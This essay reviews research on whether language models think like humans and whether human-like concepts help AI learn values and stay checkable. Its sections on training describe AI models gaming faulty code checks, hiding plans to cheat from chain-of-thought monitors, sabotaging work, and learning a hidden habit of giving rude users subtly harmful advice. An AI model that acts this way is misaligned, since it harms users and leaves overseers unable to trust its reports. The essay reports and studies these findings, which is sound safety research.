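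That still leaves many neurons to consider together. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its error from rising by more than the same 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number grew from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Someone could correctly name each of these neurons without knowing what they compute together, and Cammarata acknowledges that how much combinations matter is an open question.

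Researchers can guard against naming a neuron after a concept it doesn't represent by testing whether the description predicts the neuron's responses. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write descriptions of neurons, then asked another model to use them to judge whether a neuron would respond to a passage. The model was right 95% of the time. But the passages it had to reject were random text, which makes the test fairly easy, since a description such as "names of ships" rules out most passages.

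A harder test was to predict a neuron's activity on each token from its description. When a neuron was strongly active, using the predicted activity in place of the real activity repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture much of what neurons do. The part they miss may be noise or the result of poor wording, but it could also be where an unfamiliar concept differs from the familiar one it was named after.

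The same problem affects Cammarata's count of neurons that nobody yet understands. It includes neurons that researchers couldn't describe, but not those given a plausible name that doesn't quite fit. The image networks' dimensions also looked human until Mahner and colleagues compared them with people's in detail. A similar comparison for language models would have to check whether a neuron named "animal" responds to unusual cases, such as a sponge or a toy dog, in a way that matches people's judgments.

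## Does training push AI toward human reasoning or away from it?

AlphaZero never saw a human chess game, and it developed chess concepts that grandmasters lacked. Current language models first learn from human text, but developers then train them with reinforcement learning, the general method that produced AlphaZero. The first kind of training could push a model toward human reasoning, and the second could push it away.

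### What a model learns by predicting text

A network that predicts text well has to model whatever shaped the text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a document that asks "What is 347 × 28?" and begins a worked solution. A system that can't multiply will predict the rest badly. People's thoughts and motives shape text too. In one story that Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped write after pretraining alone, Linda asks an ex-colleague for a job reference without knowing that he wants the same job, and he writes her a lukewarm one. To continue a story like this, the network has to track what each character knows and wants. Researchers use the word "persona" for a character that a model can simulate.

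Pretraining pushes a network to represent the concepts people write about more strongly than it pushes the network to compute as people do. A network with no representation of jealousy will make worse predictions wherever jealousy matters to a story. But a network that adds correctly gets the same score whether it carries digits or, like Claude, combines an estimate with a separately computed last digit.

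### The Assistant as a character

A pretrained model will continue any document, including a conversation between a user and a helpful assistant. In one early system, developers put fourteen sample conversations before the user's request, and the model then wrote the assistant's next line. Developers now also train the model to write better lines for this character, which Marks and colleagues call the Assistant.

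According to the persona selection model, pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, which is the character users mostly deal with. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes an earlier version of this idea, the simulators framework, in which a model could play a wide range of characters, all of them short-lived products of role-play.

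We can understand the theory by treating each training example as evidence about what the Assistant is like. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network assigns a 99% probability to the Assistant being honest and 1% to it being malicious. An honest Assistant would put a security hole in someone's code without being asked once in 1,000 times, and a malicious one would do so half the time. If the network is then trained on an example of the Assistant doing this, the probability that the Assistant is malicious rises from 1% to about 83%, because 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 is about five times as large as 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.001. If the user had asked for insecure code, either kind of Assistant would probably have written it, so the probability would stay near 1%.

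Experimental results roughly match what this calculation suggests. Models that researchers trained to write insecure code began to express a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations. When the training prompts explicitly requested insecure code, the models did not show this broad change. In another experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds said that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the 1880s. Archaic bird names have nothing to do with the number of states, but they are evidence of when the writer lived.

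Studies of models' internal activity also provide evidence. OpenAI researchers found a feature in GPT-4o that strongly controlled this kind of broad misbehavior and was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Other researchers found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from less Assistant-like characters. This direction existed before the later training, when it seemed to represent helpful, professional people. Marks and colleagues warn that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, and so may be overrepresented among the features researchers find.

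If the theory is right, dangerous behavior in AI should have familiar human causes, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. Auditors could then look for deception by checking for the internal patterns that are active when a model reads about deceptive people. The theory also predicts that training on stories about admirable AIs should produce better assistants. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which more descriptions of well-behaved AI had that effect.

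The theory is less informative about reasoning. Models have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, a mistake few people with their mathematical knowledge would make. Marks and colleagues compare this to a novel in which a character says that water boils at 50°C because the author believes it. On this account, the network is simulating a knowledgeable assistant but lacks the ability to do so accurately. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because strange mistakes barely count against it even though human-like behavior counts in its favor. It also means that a model with a very human character could reach its answers by very unfamiliar steps.

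### How much does the character explain?

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, are unsure how complete their account is. One extreme view is that the network has its own goals and uses the Assistant as a mask. People who hold this view often draw the network as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from horror fiction. The opposite extreme is that the network is like an operating system running a simulation, and any goals belong to the simulated characters.

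A network could also have a simple mechanism that chooses between characters. Suppose it can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches to Bob, users are deceived even though neither character is lying, and an auditor who checked the characters for dishonesty would find none.

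One experiment counts against the view that the network only simulates. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a probability problem and a request for help poisoning a city's water, and had the model finish it. The model wrote "heads", which meant the probability problem, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before its later training, the same network had put the odds near even in similar tests. The Assistant's preferences had affected text that was supposed to be the user's. This could mean that the network itself has acquired preferences, or only that the Assistant character's traits affect everything the network writes.

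Training that rewards cheating provides another test of this theory, which predicts that a model that earns rewards by exploiting faulty checks on its code will become more like the sort of person who cheats. Anthropic researchers found this in 2025, when models that learned to cheat in real coding environments also became willing to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious people. But *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a 2026 attempt by Sid Black and colleagues to reproduce the result with open models, found consistent cheating and only inconsistent misbehavior elsewhere. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* reports cheating without serious misbehavior elsewhere when reinforcement learning was the only training used. A model may therefore be able to learn to cheat without a broader change in character. The Anthropic experiment also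 trained models on specially written documents, which may have made the broader change more likely.

Marks and colleagues expect that much more reinforcement learning could make models less like characters. They didn't notice their theory getting worse at predicting behavior during 2025, when this training grew substantially, but they didn't measure this.

### Traits that pass from stories to the Assistant

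If the Assistant is one character among many, stories about other characters might change it. *Story Imprinting* (2026), from the research group Truthful AI, tested this by training GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories, all with human characters, in which one person gives another advice. In 100 of the stories, the person seeking advice becomes insulting, and the adviser stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. The researchers then had another model play users with everyday problems that weren't in the stories.

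The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user became rude and in none where the user stayed polite. A version trained only on stories with good advice gave harmful advice to rude users 0.9% of the time. The model learned this hidden, conditional habit from fewer than 2% of its training stories, none of which mentioned an AI.

Models can also adopt the preferences of characters in their training data. The researchers wrote stories about an adviser who always gives good help with spreadsheets but whose body language suggests either enjoyment or dislike of the work. They trained another model, Kimi-K2.6, on these stories and asked it to choose between working on a spreadsheet and giving emotional support.

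| Training stories | Chose the spreadsheet | Chose logic puzzles over comforting media |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| No preference shown | 43% | 36% |
| Adviser likes spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Adviser dislikes spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

The tasks in the last column did not appear in the stories. A liking for spreadsheets clearly spread to logic puzzles, but a dislike of spreadsheets hardly did.

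The Assistant is more likely to adopt the habits of characters who resemble it. In one set of stories, helpful characters started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, and dismissive characters started talking about crows. The researchers also swapped the animals, in case one was easier to learn. The Assistant adopted the helpful characters' habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' about 10%. When a system prompt told the model to be dismissive, it adopted the dismissive characters' habit more often than the helpful characters'.

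Less obvious similarities matter too. The researchers kept the stories identical except for the university on the adviser's sweatshirt, cup or diploma. Although nobody had trained the Assistant to think of itself as an Ivy League graduate, it picked up habits from advisers linked to places like Yale 49.6% of the time, compared with 21.7% for advisers linked to less prestigious universities.

These results support the idea that models represent the Assistant much as they represent people. But the researchers think the results complicate the idea that training selects a character learned in pretraining. A story about Alex and John isn't direct evidence about who the Assistant is, and pretraining is unlikely to have supplied a character who responds to "don't" with facts about bees. They suggest that the model learns a pattern tied to an internal state, roughly "a helpful person who has just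 heard 'don't'", and follows it wherever a similar state occurs. If so, training can attach almost any habit to a type of character. Another objection to the selection idea is that people work out who they are by reflecting on what they have done, rather than by choosing from a fixed set of personalities, and AI systems may increasingly do this too.

Real training may have weaker effects. The stories were artificial, with university merchandise appearing five to eight times in each. When the researchers mixed stories for the bees-and-crows test with text similar to pretraining data, much less carried over.

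### Training a model on people's choices

A character can seem human without making the choices that people make. Social scientists often ask a model to answer surveys as a particular kind of person, such as a devout rural voter. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) found that more detailed descriptions made the simulated people less distinct from one another. Zhou, Liu and colleagues tested 57 attributes in small open models for *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026). They could often predict how training would change an attribute's effect on a model's answers, but the pattern from one model did little to help them predict another's. Models that responded more strongly to the descriptions sometimes matched real survey results less well.

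Centaur is a more direct attempt to make a model behave like people. Marcel Binz and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) converted 160 psychology experiments into text, covering over 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice from the instructions and what the person had done so far. When tested on people whose data they had left out of training, Centaur predicted choices better than the original Llama, and in nearly every experiment it did better than the specialized models psychologists had built for that experiment. It could also predict choices in modified versions of an experiment, such as one with magic carpets instead of spaceships in the cover story. Its internal activity also predicted brain scans better than the original Llama's did, although it wasn't trained on any brain scans.

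Critics reply that Centaur predicts choices without reproducing the process behind them. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur could recall 256 digits in a memory test where people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced an experiment's instructions with an instruction to always answer "J". A person who understood this would have pressed J, but Centaur often still predicted the original participants' choices.

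Part of the explanation may be that Centaur is given each person's earlier choices. If someone has picked the left-hand slot machine nine times in a row, "left" is a good prediction whether they picked it after carefully estimating the payoffs or out of superstition or boredom. A model that has to play from the beginning has no such record, and when Centaur played the game about potions, it didn't explore the way people do. Training on choices can clearly make a model's choices more human in familiar experiments. The brain scans are some evidence that Centaur's representations changed too, but the memory test shows that it doesn't share a basic limit on human thought.

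### Rewarding results

A reward for correct answers favors whichever method works better, even if that method is strange. If a strange method and a familiar one work equally well, the reward favors neither.

The starting point still matters, because a model can only strengthen what it sometimes tries. Many developers also subtract a penalty from the reward for moving too far from the original model. The usual penalty, called KL divergence, measures how much the probabilities of the model's outputs have changed. If a model simply chooses between two methods, the best trade-off between reward and penalty is

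new odds = old odds × e^(difference in success rate / β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a pretrained model uses a strange method 1% of the time, and it succeeds 90% of the time compared with 60% for the familiar one. With β = 0.1, the strange method's share rises to 17%. With β = 0.05, it rises to 80%. If the two methods work equally well, it stays at 1%. The model in that case keeps reasoning in a human way only because it started there.

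DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a model it described in January 2025, to reason with almost no human guidance. It rewarded a pretrained model for correct answers in a simple format, without first showing it worked examples. The model became far better at math, and its reasoning traces grew longer and began to include pauses to reconsider, a human habit it could have learned from text. But the traces were hard to read and mixed languages. For the next version, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the model slightly less accurate. You would expect a small loss like this if mixing languages had helped a little.

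Other models have drifted too. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research published fragments of o3's traces in which words such as "overshadow" and "disclaim" kept appearing with unclear meanings. Later that year, Arun Jose compared 14 reasoning models and found that many wrote partly illegible traces before giving readable answers. The Claude models were an exception, so reinforcement learning doesn't make this inevitable. Traces became less readable on harder questions. When Jose made one model answer using only the readable parts, its accuracy fell by about half, which suggests that the illegible parts helped it answer. But when the same model tried a question several times, the less readable attempts were not more likely to be right. Some of the text may help mainly as extra room for computation, like the meaningless numbers that helped Gemini 3 Pro.

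Keeping the text close to human writing doesn't guarantee that the reasoning stays human. When Black and colleagues added a KL penalty, their models still learned to cheat, but their reasoning traces described actually solving the problem. One likely reason is that the original model would have written something similar, so honest-sounding text incurred little penalty while cheating still received the reward.

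### Penalizing what a trace says

*CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, found that penalizing a model when its reasoning shows a plan to cheat can improve its behavior if the training pressure is light. Under stronger pressure, models learned to hide their intentions and continued to cheat.

Google looked for this kind of effect in an existing training run that put direct pressure on a model's traces. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's Gemini 4 Argon safety report. Over the run, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the traces, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of the model's shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

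If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, and mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Suspicious words fell by more than half, so the model was probably also using fewer or milder words for many of the shortcuts it still mentioned. Someone who measured cheating by counting those words would have thought it had dropped by more than half.

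This was a small run and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may not carry over. The cause is fairly clear, though. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the traces, the rate at which the model mentioned cheating stayed about the same, which Google takes as evidence that the pressure on the traces caused the drop. Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any other current model on a test of how well models control what they write in their traces.

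### Reasoning without words

Developers can also have a model reason without words. A language model normally turns its internal activity into one token, then starts the next step from that token and the stored results of earlier steps. In Coconut, a method Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta introduced in December 2024, the model instead feeds its final internal state back in as the next input. GPT-2, the small model they used, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so each token can carry at most 16 bits of information. Its internal state is a list of 768 numbers, which could hold thousands of bits.

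Hao and colleagues trained a model on written solutions, gradually replacing the written steps with internal states. With this method, called Coconut, the model got 97% right on logic puzzles that require searching through many connections, compared with 77.5% for the same model reasoning in words, and it used fewer steps. On grade-school math problems, it scored 34%, compared with 43% for reasoning in words. The internal states seemed to represent several possible next steps at once. A person solving such a puzzle, or a model writing out its reasoning, usually has to follow one path at a time and go back if it fails.

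Jonas Geiping and colleagues took another approach in 2025. Their model runs the same group of layers repeatedly before producing each token. More repetitions improved its answers on hard problems, and it learned to use them without examples of written reasoning. Both systems were small, and Coconut's lower math score shows that reasoning without words can reduce accuracy. But they show that a network trained on human text can still do much of its reasoning without putting it into words.

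Marks and colleagues are unsure whether their theory predicts that written reasoning traces will stay readable. The trace should sound like a person thinking if the network generates it as the Assistant's thoughts. But the network might instead use the trace as a workspace for producing the Assistant's answer, in which case staying in character would not require the text to be readable.

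## Do human-like concepts help an AI learn human values?

Developers can rate only a tiny fraction of the things an AI might do. In all other cases, the AI has to generalize from the rated ones, based on which cases it treats as similar. If it judges similarity differently from humans, it can get every rated case right and still get unrated cases wrong.

Wynn and colleagues give the example of a robot assistant whose owner penalizes it for stealing candy. The owner wants it to stop stealing candy and to avoid other harmful actions without trying each one first. A robot that groups actions as people do might also learn not to steal money, while one that groups them by the objects involved might only learn to leave candy alone.

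The argument is about learning what people value. An AI could learn those values perfectly and still not be guided by them, which is a separate problem.

### From two rated actions to a third

Wynn and colleagues put the argument into mathematics with Gaussian process regression, a standard method that predicts an item's score from its similarity to items with known scores. Suppose an AI has received ratings y0 and y1 for two actions, on a scale from −3 (very bad) to 3 (very good), and has to predict the rating of a new one. Let c be the similarity of the new action to each of the old ones, p the similarity between the two old ones, and v the variance, which here is an action's similarity to itself. The method gives each old rating a weight of c(v − p)/(v² − p²), which simplifies to c/(v + p). So

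predicted rating = c(y0 + y1)/(v + p).

The old ratings count for more when the new action is more like the old ones. They count for less when the old actions are like each other, because similar examples provide some of the same information.

Suppose stealing a wallet got −3, stealing candy got −2, and the new action is taking a coin from a shop. Let v = 1 and p = 0.5. If the AI shares a human sense of similarity, with c = 0.6, it predicts 0.6 × (−5)/1.5 = −2.0. If it sees little connection between the coin and the earlier thefts, with c = 0.15, it predicts −0.5. It would then treat the theft as almost harmless, so a small benefit might outweigh the predicted harm.

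Misjudging how similar the old actions are to each other changes the prediction less. If the AI has the right c but puts p at 0.8 instead of 0.5, it predicts −1.7, so it still rates the new action as clearly bad. If it has the right p but puts c at 0.3 instead of 0.6, an error of the same size, it predicts −1.0.

The example also depends on what the AI assumes about unfamiliar actions. As c falls, the prediction moves toward 0, which is neutral. An AI that treated unfamiliar actions as harmful until it learned otherwise would leave the coin alone even at c = 0.15, though it would also avoid or ask about many harmless things. A poor sense of similarity is therefore most dangerous in an AI that allows unfamiliar actions by default.

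### Fifty actions and ten values

Wynn and colleagues first tested the prediction in a simulation, giving learning programs a table of how similar each pair of actions was. They started with a table that matched the simulated moral ratings perfectly, then corrupted it by different amounts. Over more than 2,300 runs with three learning methods, programs with more accurate tables took fewer immoral actions (correlations of −0.70 to −0.80). Below a certain level of accuracy, programs with a table did worse than a standard method that learns about each action separately, because a bad table led them to apply lessons about one action to others that weren't similar.

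The simulation made success rather easy, because an accurate table indirectly contained the moral ratings. The main experiment used people's general judgments of how similar two actions are. It had 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper" and "Ask the police officer for directions to get home". For each of ten values, including morality, honesty, fairness and loyalty, 20 people rated every action from 0 to 100.

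The researchers then took similarity tables from 20 language models, the newest of which was GPT-4o from 2024, and gave each table to a simple learning program. For 1,000 steps, the program chose from a list of ten actions from one half of the set and received roughly the human rating as its reward. It then had to choose among the 25 actions in the other half without further feedback. Wynn and colleagues counted an action as bad if people had rated it below 50.

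On the new actions, programs with more human-like tables made better choices. For morality, a table's likeness to human judgments correlated at 0.63 with the average rating of the chosen actions and at −0.69 with the number of bad actions. The correlations were stronger, at 0.77 and −0.77, when likeness was measured only on pairs of one old and one new action, which fits the formula's emphasis on c. More human-like tables went with higher ratings for nine of the ten values. The exception was difficulty, perhaps because how hard an action is depends so much on who is doing it.

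The evidence that human-like concepts make the learning itself safer is weaker. During the first 1,000 steps, the correlations with average rating were only 0.08 to 0.36. For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, programs with more human-like tables took slightly more bad actions. Wynn and colleagues found that the extra bad actions were barely bad, with ratings just under 50, and that seriously bad actions were much rarer.

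A correlation across language models could arise because better models have more human-like tables and are also more useful for other reasons. To check this, the researchers gradually blended each model's table with the human one, and the results improved for every model. This is stronger evidence that the similarity judgments themselves make the difference. Blending also tested tables closer to human judgments than the models' own, which correlated with those judgments at only 0.06 to 0.40.

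The researchers also ran a control in which the "value" to learn was the number of characters in an action's description. They compared the human similarity table with one based only on length. The bad choices below are out of 1,000.

| Similarity table | What earned a high rating | Bad choices while learning | Bad choices among new actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Morality | 38 | 18 |
| Length | Morality | 594 | 438 |
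| Human | Length | 72 | 476 |
| Length | Length | 31 | 531 |

The human similarity table helped a lot in learning morality. In learning about length, it did worse than the length table during the first phase, and neither table worked well on new descriptions. Wynn and colleagues found that the length table's results depended heavily on which actions fell into which half. The length control suggests only that human concepts help with learning things those concepts track.

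In a further test, nine language models played the game themselves by reading the descriptions and earlier ratings. The worst averaged about three bad actions, and most averaged less than one. Models with more human-like similarity judgments did only slightly better (correlations of 0.10 with average rating and −0.16 with bad actions). The models had already learned that stealing is wrong, so they hardly needed the feedback, and today's models are far more capable. A human sense of similarity is therefore more likely to matter when common knowledge isn't enough, such as when a model is learning one user's unusual preferences or facing a situation nobody has written about.

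The main experiment was also much simpler than real training. The similarity tables stayed fixed, whereas a network's concepts change during training. Each choice was a single pick from a short list and required no planning. The programs also could not behave strategically, for example by choosing well only while someone was rating them.

### Learning what someone wants by watching them

An AI can also infer people's values from what they do. The usual method, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for the goals that would make a person's behavior sensible. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) shows how this method can fail when the person and the AI understand the situation differently.

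In their example, Alice wants a coffee and prefers a local bakery to a fast food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only by walking through an unlocked building. She doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes that Alice knows about the route will conclude that she prefers fast food.

The researchers built a version of this problem with mazes in which some blocks had passable notches. One program inferred only what a simulated walker wanted. Another also considered whether the walker had noticed that the notches were passable. The programs did about equally well in three of the four scenarios. In the fourth, the walker hadn't noticed the notches and could reach the preferred goal in only one of three mazes. The first program confidently picked the wrong goal, while the second picked the right one.

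When 100 people watched the same routes, 70% got the hard scenario right, and 98% or 99% got each of the others right. Their answers correlated with the second program's at 0.97 and with the first program's at 0.76. These correlations rest on only four scenarios, so the clear failure in the hard one is more informative. The researchers also told the second program exactly which feature a walker might miss. A real assistant would have to work this out from countless possibilities.

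Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) claim in *Concept Alignment* that people and AI systems have to align their concepts before anyone can try to align their values. The maze experiment supports a slightly different claim, that an AI needs an accurate model of a person's concepts but can use better ones itself. The successful program knew that the notches were passable and also considered that the walker might not know this. Similarly, in one of the researchers' practical examples, people fail to apply for financial support because they don't know they are eligible. An assistant should understand their mistake, but it couldn't help them if it made the same one.

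### When a partial resemblance is worse than none

If an AI can translate between its concepts and ours, a large but systematic difference between them might do less harm than a smaller, irregular one. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) used information theory to reach a similar conclusion in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*.

In one thought experiment, a teacher describes a new object by answering questions such as "Is it more like a robin than a bat?" The learner uses the answers to place the object among familiar things. If teacher and learner always agree about similarity, every answer is useful. If they always disagree, the learner can reverse each answer and learn just as much. The worst case is when they agree half the time, because then the answers carry no information.

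For a share of disagreements e, the number of answers needed for each useful one is at least

1/(1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)).

The number of answers needed is about 1.9 with 10% disagreement and 5.3 with 25%. At 50%, no number is enough, and at 90% the number needed falls back to 1.9. The theory therefore predicts that learners with high or low representational alignment will do better than learners with moderate alignment.

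Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested this on 491 image networks, using more than 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. The most and least human-like networks learned new categories from a few examples better than those in the middle. The table compares the five most human-like networks, the five closest to average and the five least human-like on three sets of unusual pictures.

| Pictures classified correctly | Most human-like | Average | Least human-like |
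|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that tend to fool networks | 60% | 10% | 31% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 62% | 39% | 51% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48% | 27% | 38% |

The results have the predicted shape, but the theory may not explain the good scores in the last column. Its explanation requires the learner to disagree with people more than half the time, and a network can be among the least human-like of the 491 without doing that. Sucholutsky and Griffiths also report that every network in the BEiT family had very low representational alignment and learned well from few examples, so the least human-like networks may have had other strengths.

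They conclude that representational alignment is often sufficient for learning well from little data, but not necessary. The claim that it isn't necessary is well supported, since some networks with very unhuman representations learned well. But a comparison of existing networks can't show that alignment is often sufficient. Allowing for the high-low pattern, representational alignment predicted about 20% of the variation in how well networks learned from one example per category. It predicted less for handwritten digits, which were very unlike the pictures used to measure alignment.

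The middle column matters to developers because a little training on human judgments could make a network worse if it disrupts the network's own way of organizing things without replacing it with ours. Sucholutsky and Griffiths also note that for problems where human intuitions are poor, such as protein folding, a network should follow the laws of physics instead.

### Retraining networks on human judgments

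To find out whether human-like concepts cause better generalization, researchers have to change a network's concepts and test how well it then generalizes. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues did this for vision in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), which *Nature* published in 2025.

The researchers started from a weakness in image networks, which rely mostly on appearance. These networks judge similarity fairly well among closely related things, such as breeds of dog, but worse across broad categories, such as animals. One standard network represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because they shared colors, textures or backgrounds.

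Human judgments are expensive to collect, so the researchers first made a teacher model to imitate them. They adjusted a large image network's representations to predict people's choices in odd-one-out tasks, including how uncertain people were. They then used the teacher to judge a huge number of new sets of three photographs, usually two from one broad category and one from another. Finally, they trained other networks to match the teacher's judgments, penalizing large changes to their weights so that they would keep what they had already learned.

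After this training, the networks represented lizards as more similar to other animals. The researchers also collected new judgments from 473 people. On sets of three pictures from broadly different categories, the original networks picked the same odd one out as most people 36% to 57% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. The retrained networks did so 66% to 69% of the time. A typical person agreed with the majority only 62% of the time. The networks could exceed this because a majority vote removes individual quirks. The retrained networks also tended to be more uncertain about sets that people took longer to judge.

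The retrained networks also generalized better. With one labeled example per category, their accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of network and picture collection. Accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs that networks tend to misclassify. They also did better when the test pictures showed different kinds of things than the training pictures did, such as new breeds within a familiar category.

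However, the networks learned from a large teacher network, not directly from people, so they may also have picked up some of the teacher's existing knowledge. Eight of the 40 combinations didn't improve. Muttenthaler and colleagues doubt that matching human judgments perfectly would always be desirable, since those judgments contain flaws and contradictions.

None of the tests involved values, but a robot that groups lizards with plants might not apply a lesson against hurting animals to a lizard, much like the robot that didn't count a tortoise as a pet. This kind of retraining should make that mistake less likely, but it wouldn't settle harder cases where people disagree about what the lesson covers.

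### How training on one value affects others

There is now direct evidence about how training a language model on one value affects its other values. In earlier work, for example, training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tried to predict such effects before training.

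The researchers took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its models should behave. These include giving honest feedback on creative work even when false praise is tempting, and respecting a user's choices after voicing concerns. The researchers trained four open models on 49 of the values, one value at a time, using two training methods. They then tested each trained model on all 66 values with thousands of scenarios in which two values conflicted.

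The score for each pair of values measures how much training on the first value changed how often a model followed the second. If a model followed the second value in 60% of the relevant scenarios before training and 80% after, it closed half of the gap to 100% and scored 0.5. If it dropped to 30%, it lost half of its original rate and scored −0.5.

The researchers compared several ways of predicting these scores. One used a text-comparison program to measure how similar the written descriptions of two values were. Another used the model's internal activity. For each value, they averaged the activity on responses that followed it and subtracted the average on responses that went against it. They then measured how similar the resulting patterns were for different values.

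Similarity between the descriptions had almost no predictive value, with a correlation of 0.05. The best methods based on internal activity reached 0.45. No similarity measure could score above about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on honesty may affect tact more than training on tact affects honesty. A correlation of 0.45 leaves most of the variation unexplained, but it is enough to help developers anticipate some side effects before they train a model.

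Internal activity also helped predict how firmly a model would hold to its values. Liu and colleagues trained 64 versions of one model, each on a different set of six values. They then inserted a reply that went against those values into a conversation, as if the model had written it, and had the user ask for more. Models were more likely to return to their values when the six values had similar internal patterns (a correlation of 0.43). Similarity between the values' descriptions was again a weak predictor (0.12).

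These results support the first step of the argument for human-like concepts, since what a model learns about one value spreads to others partly according to which values the model represents as similar. They don't show whether people would consider the same values similar. They also don't show that human judgments would predict the spread badly, because a program, rather than people, compared the descriptions of the values. The same program predicted the spread much better when it compared examples of behavior instead. People might also predict it better if they thought about how someone with each value would act.

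To find out, researchers could ask people how similar the 66 values are, then check whether models that agree with those judgments have fewer surprising side effects. Comparing existing models might not reveal much, because their internal maps of the values were already very alike, with an average correlation of 0.84. A better test would be to change a model's map deliberately, as Muttenthaler and colleagues did with images, then train the model on one value and see which others are affected.

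## Would human-like reasoning make an AI easier to predict and check?

An AI with imperfect values would be less dangerous if people could tell when it was likely to go wrong and catch its mistakes in time. The argument that human-like reasoning would help has three premises. First, people predict other minds by analogy with their own. Second, they find familiar reasoning easier to follow and know from experience how it fails. Third, they have built laws, audits and professional rules around human failings, so existing safeguards would suit an AI that failed in the same ways.

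Each premise relies on a different kind of similarity between AI and humans. We can predict an AI's mistakes by analogy only if its errors resemble ours. We can follow its reasoning only if the procedure is familiar and we have a faithful account of it. Institutions depend mostly on human limits, such as how much one person can do in a day.

### Guessing where an AI will fail

Keswani and colleagues cite research suggesting that people interpret others' thinking by comparing it with their own, and that setting their own perspective aside takes extra effort. People seem to treat language models in much the same way. Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 examples of how people's expectations of a system changed after they saw it get a question right or wrong. These expectations changed in consistent ways that often didn't match the models' abilities.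 When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them. For example, someone who can do college physics can nearly always do long division, but a user who assumes the same of a model will sometimes be wrong.

This finding supports the premise that people predict by analogy, and it gives us a reason to want AI errors that resemble ours. It doesn't show that a more human-like model would be easier to predict, because the models in the study differed in many other ways.

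Nina Grgić-Hlača, Claude Castelluccia and Krishna Gummadi came closer to testing this in 2022, with experiments in which 901 people received advice from decision aids whose errors resembled human errors to varying degrees. People considered the aids with more human-like errors more useful, accurate and predictable, but this doesn't show that they could actually predict the errors. A better test would keep accuracy the same, vary how human-like the mistakes are, and ask people to say in advance which cases the AI will get wrong. There doesn't seem to be a study of this kind on current language models.

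People can also learn to predict a machine that doesn't reason like them. For example, anyone can learn that a pocket calculator fails when a number is too long for the display. In experiments by Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2019), people were better at deciding when to overrule an AI adviser if its errors followed a simple, consistent rule.

A partial likeness could even make prediction worse. The more a system resembles a person, the more confidently people will expect it to act like one, including where it doesn't. Go players, for example, wouldn't expect a champion to overlook a ring of stones that is about to be captured, but the Go program KataGo did.

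### Do familiar explanations help people catch mistakes?

Explanations from AI systems often don't help much. Keswani and colleagues report that even experts frequently misunderstand them, and that researchers have checked whether people understand the results for fewer than 1% of methods for explaining AI. Specialists have trouble with explanations that don't follow their field's reasoning, and physicians especially like those that mirror their own thinking. Familiar reasoning therefore seems likely to be easier to follow, but Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this directly.

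People may not catch more of an AI's mistakes even if its reasoning is easier to follow. Tirtha Chanda and colleagues (2024) built an AI that diagnosed melanoma and explained its diagnoses in terms dermatologists use. The explanations increased the dermatologists' trust in the AI and their confidence in their own diagnoses, and trust was higher when the AI's reasons overlapped more with theirs. But their diagnoses were not significantly more accurate than when the AI gave no explanation. This may be because people feel confirmed when an AI gives the same reasons they would, even when those reasons lead both to the wrong diagnosis.

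A familiar explanation can also be false, like Claude's claim that it carried the one. It may mislead more than a strange explanation, because a listener who recognizes every step has little reason to look further. So Keswani and colleagues want AI that both reasons as its users do and reports that reasoning faithfully.

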